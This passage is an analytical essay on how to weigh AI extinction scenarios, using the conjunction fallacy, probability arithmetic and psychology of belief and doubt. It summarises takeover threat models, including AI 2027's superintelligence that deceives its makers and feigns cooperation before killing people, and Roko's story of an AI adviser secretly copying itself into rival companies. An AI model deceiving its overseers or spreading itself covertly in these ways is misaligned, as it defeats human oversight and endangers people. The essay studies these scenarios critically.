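Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda as outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They made the same mistake about Bill, described as lifeless and good at mathematics, when they ranked "an accountant who plays jazz" above "plays jazz". The more detailed statement ranked higher in all twelve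 comparisons, including those with doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability.

Perhaps people who see both statements take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Collins quotes a reply to this objection in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. In another version of the experiment, each participant saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five. The feminist bank teller still got a better average rank (3.3, where 1 is most probable) than the bank teller (4.4).

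Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, on average about 0.47% against 0.14%, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky concludes that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. The same question applies to the takeover scenario in his own book.

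A woman might give "AI ends humanity" a 2% chance, then hear a detailed story in which AI does this with a hacked laboratory and an engineered virus, and give that story 5%. By the conjunction rule, the story can't be more likely than the general outcome, so one of her numbers must change, but the rule doesn't determine which. She should raise the 2% if the story reminded her of a danger she had overlooked, or lower the 5% if it was merely vivid.

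### What a list does to an estimate

"AI ends humanity" is a short phrase that covers many possible events. Listing those events separately, which is called unpacking, tends to raise people's estimates of the overall probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory of judgement around this effect. In one experiment, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths had natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%.

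The students might have taken the list as a hint that those causes were common, so Tversky and Koehler also ran a test in which a random digit determined the question. A participant whose phone number ended in 3, for example, estimated what share of couples had three children. Participants had no reason to take a random digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

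Unpacking the alternatives has the opposite effect. A listener's estimate will probably rise after an activist lists eight ways for AI to kill everyone and drop after a sceptic lists eight ways for such a plan to fail, even if the listener already knew everything on both lists. A fairer method is to unpack both survival and catastrophe, then check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject weighing one set of stories against another. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they imagine someone who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone could fill a book with stories of how this came about, but the outcome would still be very unlikely because it is so specific. They say much the same about hopeful stories of superintelligence, which they think require the future to follow one narrow path.

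Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the number of stories proves nothing. But nearly everyone wants a future with people in it, while nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, and they say that a narrow outcome can happen if the dominant forces in the world aim for it. So whether survival is unlikely depends on whether people can give AI systems the aims they intend, which is step 2 of the argument. People could also survive in many different futures, including some in which machines are in charge.

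### One route, ten routes and a shared first step

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is

0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

Now suppose there are ten such routes to extinction and they are independent, meaning that what happens on one route tells us nothing about the others. Each fails with a probability of 31/32, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

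1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 27%

Ten unlikely stories can therefore add up to a serious risk. But routes to an AI catastrophe are not independent, because nearly all of them begin with somebody building a very capable AI. If the ten routes share their first step and differ in the other four, the total is

0.5 × [1 − (15/16)¹⁰] ≈ 24%

However many routes people add, this total can never exceed 50%, since none of them can happen if the first step fails.

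| | Independent routes | Routes that share the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten routes | 27% | 24% |
| Nine routes, after someone refutes one | 25% | 22% |
| Five routes, after someone refutes five | 15% | 14% |
| A hundred routes | 96% | just under 50% |
| Ten routes, with the shared step at 10% instead of 50% | – | 5% |

Refuting one of ten routes lowers the total by only about two percentage points. If a biologist shows that no virus could kill everyone, a worried person should lower her estimate a little instead of telling him that he has missed the point. But he can't conclude that humanity is safe. Newport's doubt about whether language models will lead to superintelligence affects the total much more, because it applies to the step that the routes share.

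A long list of routes may also contain fewer distinct routes than it seems to. If ten scenarios share their first four steps and differ only in the weapon the AI uses at the end, their total probability is about 6%, only double the 3% for a single route.

### How multiplying can make a danger look too small

Doubters often point out that a scenario that depends on many uncertain steps is unlikely. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that most doomsday scenarios rely on "compounding assumptions", for example that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes human control, that it is centralised, that it becomes agentic (able to pursue goals on its own), and that it decides to destroy humanity. Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance and multiplies them gets about a 3% chance that all five are true.

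This figure could easily be too low. Not all of the steps are necessary, since many separate systems could be as dangerous as one central one, and an AI could wipe people out as a side effect without deciding to. The steps may also depend on one another, and Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead for this reason. For example, an AI that can pursue goals on its own is much more likely to escape control than one that can't. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other four has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 33%, about ten times as high.

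The answer also depends on how many steps someone divides the chain into. If he splits each of the five steps in two and gives each half 50% out of habit, his estimate falls from 3% to 0.1%, although the risk itself hasn't changed. Few people are willing to give a step 98%, even when it is nearly certain.

A doubter can test his method on something that has already happened. In 1961, a careful person could have listed ten things that had to go right before Americans walked on the moon, given each a 70% chance, and multiplied them to get about 3%. One success doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but the estimate leaves out the thousands of engineers who were working on every step and would try again when something failed. AI companies will also try again if one approach to superintelligence fails. People trying to stop a dangerous AI can try more than once too, unless their first failure is fatal.

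### Three scenarios and what they assume

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed scenario. In it, a fictional American company automates programming and then AI research. Its systems begin to deceive their makers, and the people in charge see warning signs but carry on because China is close behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, a superintelligence pretends to cooperate until robots can run the economy, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down in time, and a small group of people stays in control.

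Early in 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the story. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, but it tests only the early part of the story. Fast progress in programming is no evidence that an AI will want to kill people or be able to. Slow progress counts against the dates more than against the sequence of events, and the same story without dates was always more probable.

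Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, discusses the biological ending in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a human into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares suggests that an AI could use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks both of them overlook how hard the work is. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse, and adds that laws and the police already control the supply chains for such weapons. His objection is a reason to think this route less likely, though it is weaker against an AI that can fail many times without anyone noticing.

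The pseudonymous blogger Roko replied to Aaronson, Shermer and Smith in 2023. Some worried people had answered doubts like theirs with stories about nanotechnology, but Roko argued that ordinary weapons such as drones, robots, viruses and cyberattacks would be enough if a brilliant strategist controlled them. In his story, a company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't understand. The adviser keeps supplying inventions, secretly copies itself into rival companies' systems, and encourages everyone to automate their factories and armies to keep up. By the time machines run the economy, there are many ways to kill everyone. Roko thinks the automation is the hard part, because an AI that killed its human workers too early would be left with an economy that didn't work.

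His story would still hold if any one weapon were shown not to work, and its events could take days or twenty years. But every version requires an AI, or a group of AIs, to control all the leading laboratories without anyone finding out in time. He also assumes from the start that the AI is hostile and vastly more capable than people. He was replying to people who couldn't see how the language models of 2023 could lead to extinction, but his story doesn't explain how such a model would become the machine he describes.

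Humanity could lose control gradually, without a hostile AI or a secret plan. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose influence as AI systems replaced them in work, culture and government, until institutions no longer served human interests and nobody could reverse the change. Atoosa Kasirzadeh described smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that build up until society collapses.

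Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out how people would react. The accounts include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, so society moves towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks this is implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI will often be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also doubts that the United States, the European Union and China would all lose control in the same way, because their institutions are very different.

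Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Looms and threshing machines spread despite the revolts against them, and he accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain a revolution. The differences between regions may also protect people less than Jedlička suggests. If three regions each have a 50% chance of losing control and their fates are independent, there is a 13% chance that all three do. If the same competition drives them all, the chance could be close to 50%. Jedlička does think that fear of advanced AI could cause serious upheaval before such AI arrives.

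The three scenarios need different things to be true:

| Assumption | *AI 2027*, worse ending | Roko's story | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes | Far beyond people | Far beyond people | Better than experts in many fields |
| AI systems turn against people | Yes | Yes | Not necessary |
| AI systems hide their aims | Yes | Yes | Not necessary |
| Machines can run the economy alone | Yes | Yes | Largely |
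| How human resistance fails | People notice too late | People notice too late | It fails for decades, almost everywhere |
| How people die | Biological weapons | Any of several weapons | They may not |

The table shows which evidence is relevant to each scenario. Counting the assumptions won't tell us which scenario is most likely, because one improbable assumption can lower a scenario's probability more than five safe ones. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A test showing that AI systems had become much better at deception would make the first two scenarios more likely, but it would hardly affect the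 likelihood of the gradual one.

A permanent loss of control is also at least as probable as any story in which people lose control and then die. Someone who finds the deaths in *AI 2027* far-fetched may still find the events leading up to them plausible.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a 2025 study of whether an AI with the goal of killing everyone could do it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says the team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

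The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that cut themselves off. The team also concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, though a large enough release of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth fit for people.

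So two of the three routes remained open, though extremely hard. The team also decided that an AI would need four things on any route:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse

These work like the shared step in the arithmetic. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the overall probability could not exceed about 6%, however many weapons were available. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day.

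The first requirement is open to question, because many worried people expect extinction as a side effect. Soares told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that AI systems trying to run more computers might transform the world into one where people can't live. The third requirement may also be unnecessary if the AI has robots to do the work. The RAND team asked a useful question, whether a deliberate attempt could succeed, but a negative answer would not have ruled out extinction as a side effect.

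The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods chosen by humans. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people, and then take as long as it liked to cause extinction. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The example is good evidence that a conquest may require few deaths, but the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and the example doesn't show how an AI would get one. One commenter fairly replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, which means the study can't reassure anyone who is mainly afraid of losing control.

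Vermeer sounded more dismissive after Coxon's warning. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he says that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because they all depend on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. The columnist adds that the RAND team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out. This goes further than Vermeer's own article, which treated two routes to extinction as possible.

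Vermeer is right that nobody can test a whole chain of events that ends in extinction, but some of the links are testable, such as how well AI systems persuade people and how quickly health authorities detect an unfamiliar disease. His argument also applies to confident predictions of survival. The claim that isolated communities would survive a deliberate attack by something smarter than them is as hard to test as the claim that they wouldn't.

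### Toby Walsh's list

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, also tried to answer the question in September 2026. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* carries his list of five scenarios, which he orders roughly from the vaguest to the most precise:

1. A superintelligence kills us in a way that we could never predict.
2. An AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.
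3. An AI makes and releases a biological weapon.
4. An AI starts a nuclear war.
5. AI causes job losses, misinformation, political division and loneliness, and society breaks down until it can no longer support human life.

Walsh thinks the scenarios also become more probable as the list goes on. This seems to break the conjunction rule, which says that a precise story can't be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. If the first scenario means "a superintelligence kills everyone somehow", it includes every case in which a superintelligence does so with a virus, so it can't be less probable than those cases. In the same way, "Linda is a bank teller" can't be less probable than "Linda is a feminist bank teller".

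Walsh's order makes sense if the two scenarios are mutually exclusive. The first could mean that an AI kills everyone by a method no human could think of, which excludes viruses and nuclear weapons. The conjunction rule doesn't determine which of two mutually exclusive scenarios is more likely. A detective who has evidence about the butler can consistently think it more likely that he did it with a candlestick than that a stranger did it by unknown means. Walsh could say that we know viruses and nuclear weapons exist, but not whether undiscovered methods do.

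Even on this reading, his ranking is doubtful if it refers to extinction. He ranks nuclear war as the second most likely way for AI to kill everyone, yet he says nuclear weapons might kill half of humanity, mostly through famine. He seems to be judging how likely each disaster is to begin, and a nuclear war may well be more likely to begin than a plot to make paperclips.

The fifth scenario isn't precise either. Its early stages are easy to believe because AI already spreads misinformation, but Walsh barely explains how a divided and lonely society would lose the ability to support human life at any scale. People have kept having children through civil wars and the collapse of empires. A likely beginning can make an unlikely ending more believable, much as Linda's feminism made it easier to believe she worked in a bank.

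Some of his reassurances are also weaker than they sound. He argues that a paperclip-making AI would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings power, but people who fear such an AI expect it to act without seeking permission. He also says that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, but this is only a tendency among natural viruses, and the RAND team thought a designed combination might avoid it.

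On nuclear weapons, Walsh and Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer quoted by Scripps News, draw different lessons from Stuxnet. This computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges even though they were not connected to the internet. Khlaaf stresses that somebody had to bring the worm in on a USB stick, while Walsh concludes that attackers can get around the lack of a connection. Both are right, and an AI that wanted to do the same would need a person or a robot to carry the stick.

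### Questions to put to any scenario

These questions apply to hopeful stories as well as frightening ones. For example, someone might hear on the radio that by 2029 a rogue AI will shut down the world's power grids and everyone will starve.

- What exactly happens at the end? A long blackout could kill a great many people, but farmers who have never had electricity could carry on growing food. The story describes a catastrophe and calls it extinction.
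- Which details could go? Without the date and the power grids, what remains is "an AI does something that stops people from getting food", which is more probable and harder to refute.
- Which steps does it share with other scenarios? It needs a very capable AI that acts against people, so a listener who doubts that anyone will build one doesn't need to study power grids.
- How likely is each step once the earlier ones have happened? An AI that has taken over one country's grid can probably take over a second that uses the same software, so multiplying a small chance by itself for each country would give too low a figure.
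- Who would try to stop it, and why would they fail? Engineers can run many power stations by hand, so the storyteller has to explain what happens to the engineers.
- What does the AI itself need? This one would cut off its own electricity, unless it had already built a separate supply.
- What would we see first, and what would change the storyteller's mind? Khlaaf wants claims that people can prove or disprove. If small, unexplained intrusions into power stations would make the story more likely, a few years of careful monitoring without finding any should make it less so.

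## Weigh the other explanations, for doubt and for belief

Someone can ask all these questions about a scenario, get sensible answers and still not believe it. A friend who is worried about AI may decide that the doubter can't imagine the catastrophe. But the doubter might also be hoping it isn't true, protecting his job, siding with his party, distrusting the companies that give the warnings, remembering predicted doomsdays that never came, or just thinking that AI isn't that capable.

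All of these explanations sound plausible in conversation, so it helps to compare their predictions. If imagination is the obstacle, describing the same danger in a way that is easier to imagine should make him more worried. If one of the other explanations is right, the new description will make little difference, and something else will change how worried he is.

### Wishful thinking and money

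Motivated reasoning leans towards the conclusion a person would like to reach. People often do this by demanding better evidence for bad news than for good news. They rarely just choose to believe what suits them. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a test strip. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought it meant a deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

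A demand for a mechanism can work the same way. Suppose someone wants every step of an AI takeover explained, but accepts "we'd just switch it off" without asking who would do it or when. They are holding the bad news to a stricter standard than the good news. A weak imagination wouldn't explain the difference, since a successful shutdown also has many details to imagine.

Optimism bias, the tendency to expect one's own future to go better than other people's, is a weaker explanation. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 students to compare their chances with those of their classmates. On average, they thought themselves more likely to own a home and less likely to have a heart attack before 40. But extinction would kill everyone, and people who are hopeful about their own lives are often gloomy about their country. Optimism bias better explains why someone would expect AI to take other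 people's jobs but not their own.

Money can affect how people read evidence, as well as what they say in public. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same file on a motorcycle accident, assigned them to the injured rider's side or the other driver's, and paid them a bonus for correctly predicting what a judge would award. Those on the rider's side predicted about $14,500 more. The gap was much smaller when people read the file before learning their side. An engineer with shares in an AI company may read papers about AI risk with a similar bias and still be completely sincere.

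If money is the cause, people's views should change when their jobs do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). That suggests a job can affect what people say, though not necessarily what they think. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while working for Anthropic, so being paid by an AI company doesn't reliably stop people from worrying about the risk.

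In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Carissa Véliz says that tech executives may overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them. This explanation would apply only to the rich. If she's right, they should be calmest about disasters that a bunker might keep out, such as a pandemic.

### Party and distrust

People sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the solution. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay asked Americans whether they accepted a scientific forecast of global warming. When the proposed solution was tighter regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast. When it was the free market, 55% did. The warming was equally easy to picture in both cases, so imagination can't explain the difference.

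The same could happen with AI, since most people who warn about it want governments to restrict it. You could ask a doubter whether the risk would seem more believable if the remedy were one he already supported, such as prizes for private safety research. Party affiliation can't explain much of the doubt, though, since most Democrats in the ABC poll didn't see a high risk of extinction either.

People can distrust warnings about AI without disliking the proposed remedy. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng (2025) argues that companies training large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, and that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to interest investors. The American Conservative's columnist has distrusted scientists more generally since the covid pandemic, and says, "After Fauci, nobody is just going to take them at their word."

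If distrust is the obstacle, people should find the same warning more convincing from somebody with nothing to gain, even if that person describes the danger badly. It is reasonable to discount a warning from a company with something to gain, but doing so only returns doubters to their earlier estimate of the risk. They should also discount the company's assurances that its product is safe.

### Doomsdays that never came

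The American Conservative's columnist has no trouble imagining the end of the world. As a child he hid under a wooden desk in nuclear drills and thought it would be a miracle if he reached his tenth birthday. Scientists later warned him about nuclear winter and, after the Cold War, climate change. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* expresses the same weariness, telling AI to "get in line" behind the other threats. *Existential risk I don't get it* cites older fears that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

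False alarms make people respond less to later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The residents could presumably imagine a tornado, so a lack of imagination probably doesn't explain their weaker response.

A more vivid scenario could therefore backfire with these doubters, because it sounds like the last false alarm. They need to hear how this warning differs from earlier ones, which depends on the ones they have in mind. Millions of people ride in lifts without getting brain fever, so that prediction failed. But most warnings about nuclear war were about what would happen if one broke out, and none has, so they haven't been tested. The argument for AI risk is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. Only predictions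 with dates, such as Coxon's, can fail just because time passes.

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of people worried about AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". As his main example, Mock argues that they spent years warning about uncontrollable machines and didn't consider what the American government would do with a technology they had called the hinge of history. This is a good reason to distrust their forecasts about politics, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence's aims could differ from ours.

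### Plain disagreement about what AI can do

Many doubters think AI is less capable, or will improve less, than worried people expect. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing from animals to people to superintelligence, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that one system can still be more intelligent than another. He cites a joke paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, but a cruise ship is still clearly bigger than a person.

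Alexander also points to Pinker's failed predictions. In 2022 the two joined a debate about questions that early models got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to answer these correctly and Pinker didn't. GPT-4 got them right. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on Pinker's open letter of September 2026, he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. He still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, but takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously.

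Doubts about AI's capability should shrink as AI gets better, as Noah Smith's did after language models learned to write code. A better story about killer viruses should hardly affect them.

### What *Why They Disagree* found

*Why They Disagree*, a paper by the business school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, provides the best evidence on how much of the dispute is plain disagreement. They studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host interviews AI researchers, entrepreneurs and critics for two or three hours at a time. They released the paper in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers 491 of the 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

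They had language models do the reading, in four stages:

1. Summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Break each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them, including premises the guest had assumed but not stated.
3. Pair every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest, and keep the pairs that nobody could consistently believe together.
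4. Find the premises on which each pair conflicted, and separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two guests settled a root.

At each stage, two models worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The researchers ended up with 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, which gave 7,526 conflicting pairs.

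Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects AI to develop gradually and people to find countermeasures along the way. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever, because that would require complex software that never contains a bug. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. They disagree on seven points, but four of those disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

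Across all the pairs, the researchers compared what the guests disagreed about with what they talked about:

| Type of premise | Example from LeCun or Yampolskiy | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and will modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
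| Factual | People have found countermeasures to past technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Permanent control amounts to a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about cause and effect or forecasts. The guests talked most about present and past facts, but disagreed about them only half as often as the facts' share of the conversation would suggest. Many pessimists argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, or that technology would outpace oversight. Optimists tended to reply that nobody has a credible route to superintelligence in the near future, or that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

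So these optimists had causal stories of their own, which counts against the idea that they doubted because they couldn't picture how AI would develop. Across all AI topics, their arguments averaged 5.5 premises, nearly as many as the pessimists' 5.9. The guests often skipped part of the explanation for their forecasts, leaving about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with 5% of the forecasts themselves.

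The study can't show that motives don't matter, and the researchers make no claims about why the podcast guests argue as they do. A man who dismisses AI risk to protect his shares will still offer causal arguments on a podcast, because admitting his financial interest would persuade nobody. Podcast guests are also better informed than most people. Two doctoral students fully accepted 196 of a sample of 200 arguments that the models had extracted, but they didn't check how the models had classified the disagreements. The researchers worry that a dispute about causes and forecasts could become one about identity and values, which evidence would be much less likely to settle.

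### Two explanations of one sceptic

TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* is a typical sceptical column. The columnist can imagine AI contributing to disaster through autonomous weapons or by making weapons of mass destruction easier to design, but blames the humans who would use such weapons. The columnist writes that a language model "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind", and complains that talk of doom inflates the claims of the companies selling AI.

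The columnist might doubt the risk because of a low opinion of what AI can do, or because of distrust of the industry. These explanations predict different answers to the same question:

| Follow-up question | If the doubt is about what AI can do | If the doubt comes from distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Would Coxon's warning worry you more if it came from academics who take no money from AI companies? | No, a program without a mind can't decide to kill anyone, whoever gives the warning | Yes |
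| Would you worry more if OpenAI showed a model making a plan nobody had given it and pursuing it for weeks? | Yes | Not until outsiders had repeated the test |

If the columnist answered no to the first question and yes to the second, a worried friend should explain what current systems can do and why a chess program can pursue a win without having a mind. Explaining that Coxon has nothing to gain wouldn't help. If the answers were the other way round, independent tests would help more. Someone who answers yes to both probably has both doubts. Someone who answers no to both may have another reason for doubt, or may not want to believe in the risk, and it would be fair to ask what evidence they would accept.

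### Gloom, anthropomorphism and group pressure

Critics explain belief in AI risk in similar ways. Some see it as part of a general gloom. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times essay, describes climate alarm, covid and AI as high points of a single, wider dread. It suggests that all three give people the feeling in the stomach that comes with sensing a sudden loss of control.

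Some people who fear AI also expect the worst of most other things, but many of the most worried have been unusually hopeful about technology, which suggests that gloom is not the main cause of their fear. About ten years ago, the journalist Mark O'Connell spent months listening to people worried about AI in San Francisco, London and Oxford, as he recalls in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). He links their figurehead, Nick Bostrom, to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.

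People easily anthropomorphize, or see human qualities in things that aren't human. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and nearly all of them described the shapes as characters with intentions, such as a bully chasing a couple. Pinker thinks people do something similar with AI. In a debate quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

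That may be true of people whose fears come from films, but commenters on the debate replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, which would give a system a reason to seek power even if it didn't desire power for its own sake. People can also anthropomorphise in the reassuring direction, by expecting an AI to feel gratitude to its makers or to see that killing is wrong. If anthropomorphism were behind the worry, learning that AI has no human drives should reassure people. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry partly because they expect an AI's drives to be nothing like ours.

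In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker blames belief in existential risk from AI on a bad habit of starting with a few assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. He says parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities have the same habit, and that some of their members are also believers (effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good).

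Groups can change what people say. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of their answers followed the actors. People conformed far less when they could write their answers privately. If group pressure explains belief in AI risk, that belief should be weaker in anonymous surveys and among outsiders. Most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey presumably belonged to neither community, yet the median estimate was still 5%. Group pressure might help explain an estimate of 90%, but it doesn't explain 5% well. Doubters also face group pressure, in laboratories where colleagues laugh at anyone who mentions extinction.

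### Philip Ball and the marketing explanation

The crudest version of the marketing explanation relies only on who benefits. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) suggests that Bill Gates's proposals for AI would give Silicon Valley the powers of government. But it also quotes him as wanting elected officials, health workers and community leaders to decide, not the AI companies. The article makes a stronger point when it quotes Marcus, who says that groups warning about AI may have raised close to a billion dollars, because charities can also have a financial interest in alarm.

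Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes a better case because he doesn't accuse everybody of lying. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. In his account, the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and now believes it. Fear then helps sell the product, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. The media repeat the claims without asking where they come from. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything else.

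Ball also objects to calling the AI agents in that incident "rogue", because the word takes responsibility away from the company. He cites Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She adds that staff could have switched the model off if they had been paying attention.

This is a plausible explanation of why Coxon's post got so much coverage when similar warnings had not. It is less convincing as an explanation of where the belief came from. The people O'Connell met were already convinced when AI was, in his words, "still basically an abstract notion" with few products to advertise, and Good was writing about self-improving machines in 1965. If the warnings were mainly marketing, people should tend to stop giving them when they leave the industry, but Hinton and Coxon became better known for their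 warnings after they left.

Mitchell's point matters more than Ball's story about the industry because it is evidence about the risk. If the staff could easily have stopped the agents, we learn little from the incident about whether people can control AI. But the staff would have had to be paying attention, and a worried person could reply that people lose control of things by not paying attention.

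Marcus makes a different complaint, that people who wanted to slow AI down helped speed it up by giving the companies free publicity. He may be right even if none of them intended this and the danger they were warning about is real.

### A century of expected catastrophes

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the strongest case for a social explanation, because it compares different periods instead of guessing at motives. It argues that for about a century people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, and have only changed which technology they blame. Civilisation has survived while they feared modern war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI.

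The essay also describes times when this fear was missing. Medieval Christians sometimes expected the world to end, but through divine judgement, and they looked forward to a paradise afterwards. Hardly anyone predicted a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution. In the 19th century some intellectuals worried that Britain would run out of coal and its industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, the fear suddenly became widespread. If predictions of doom depend on the mood of a society, people today would probably be predicting doom even if AI were harmless.

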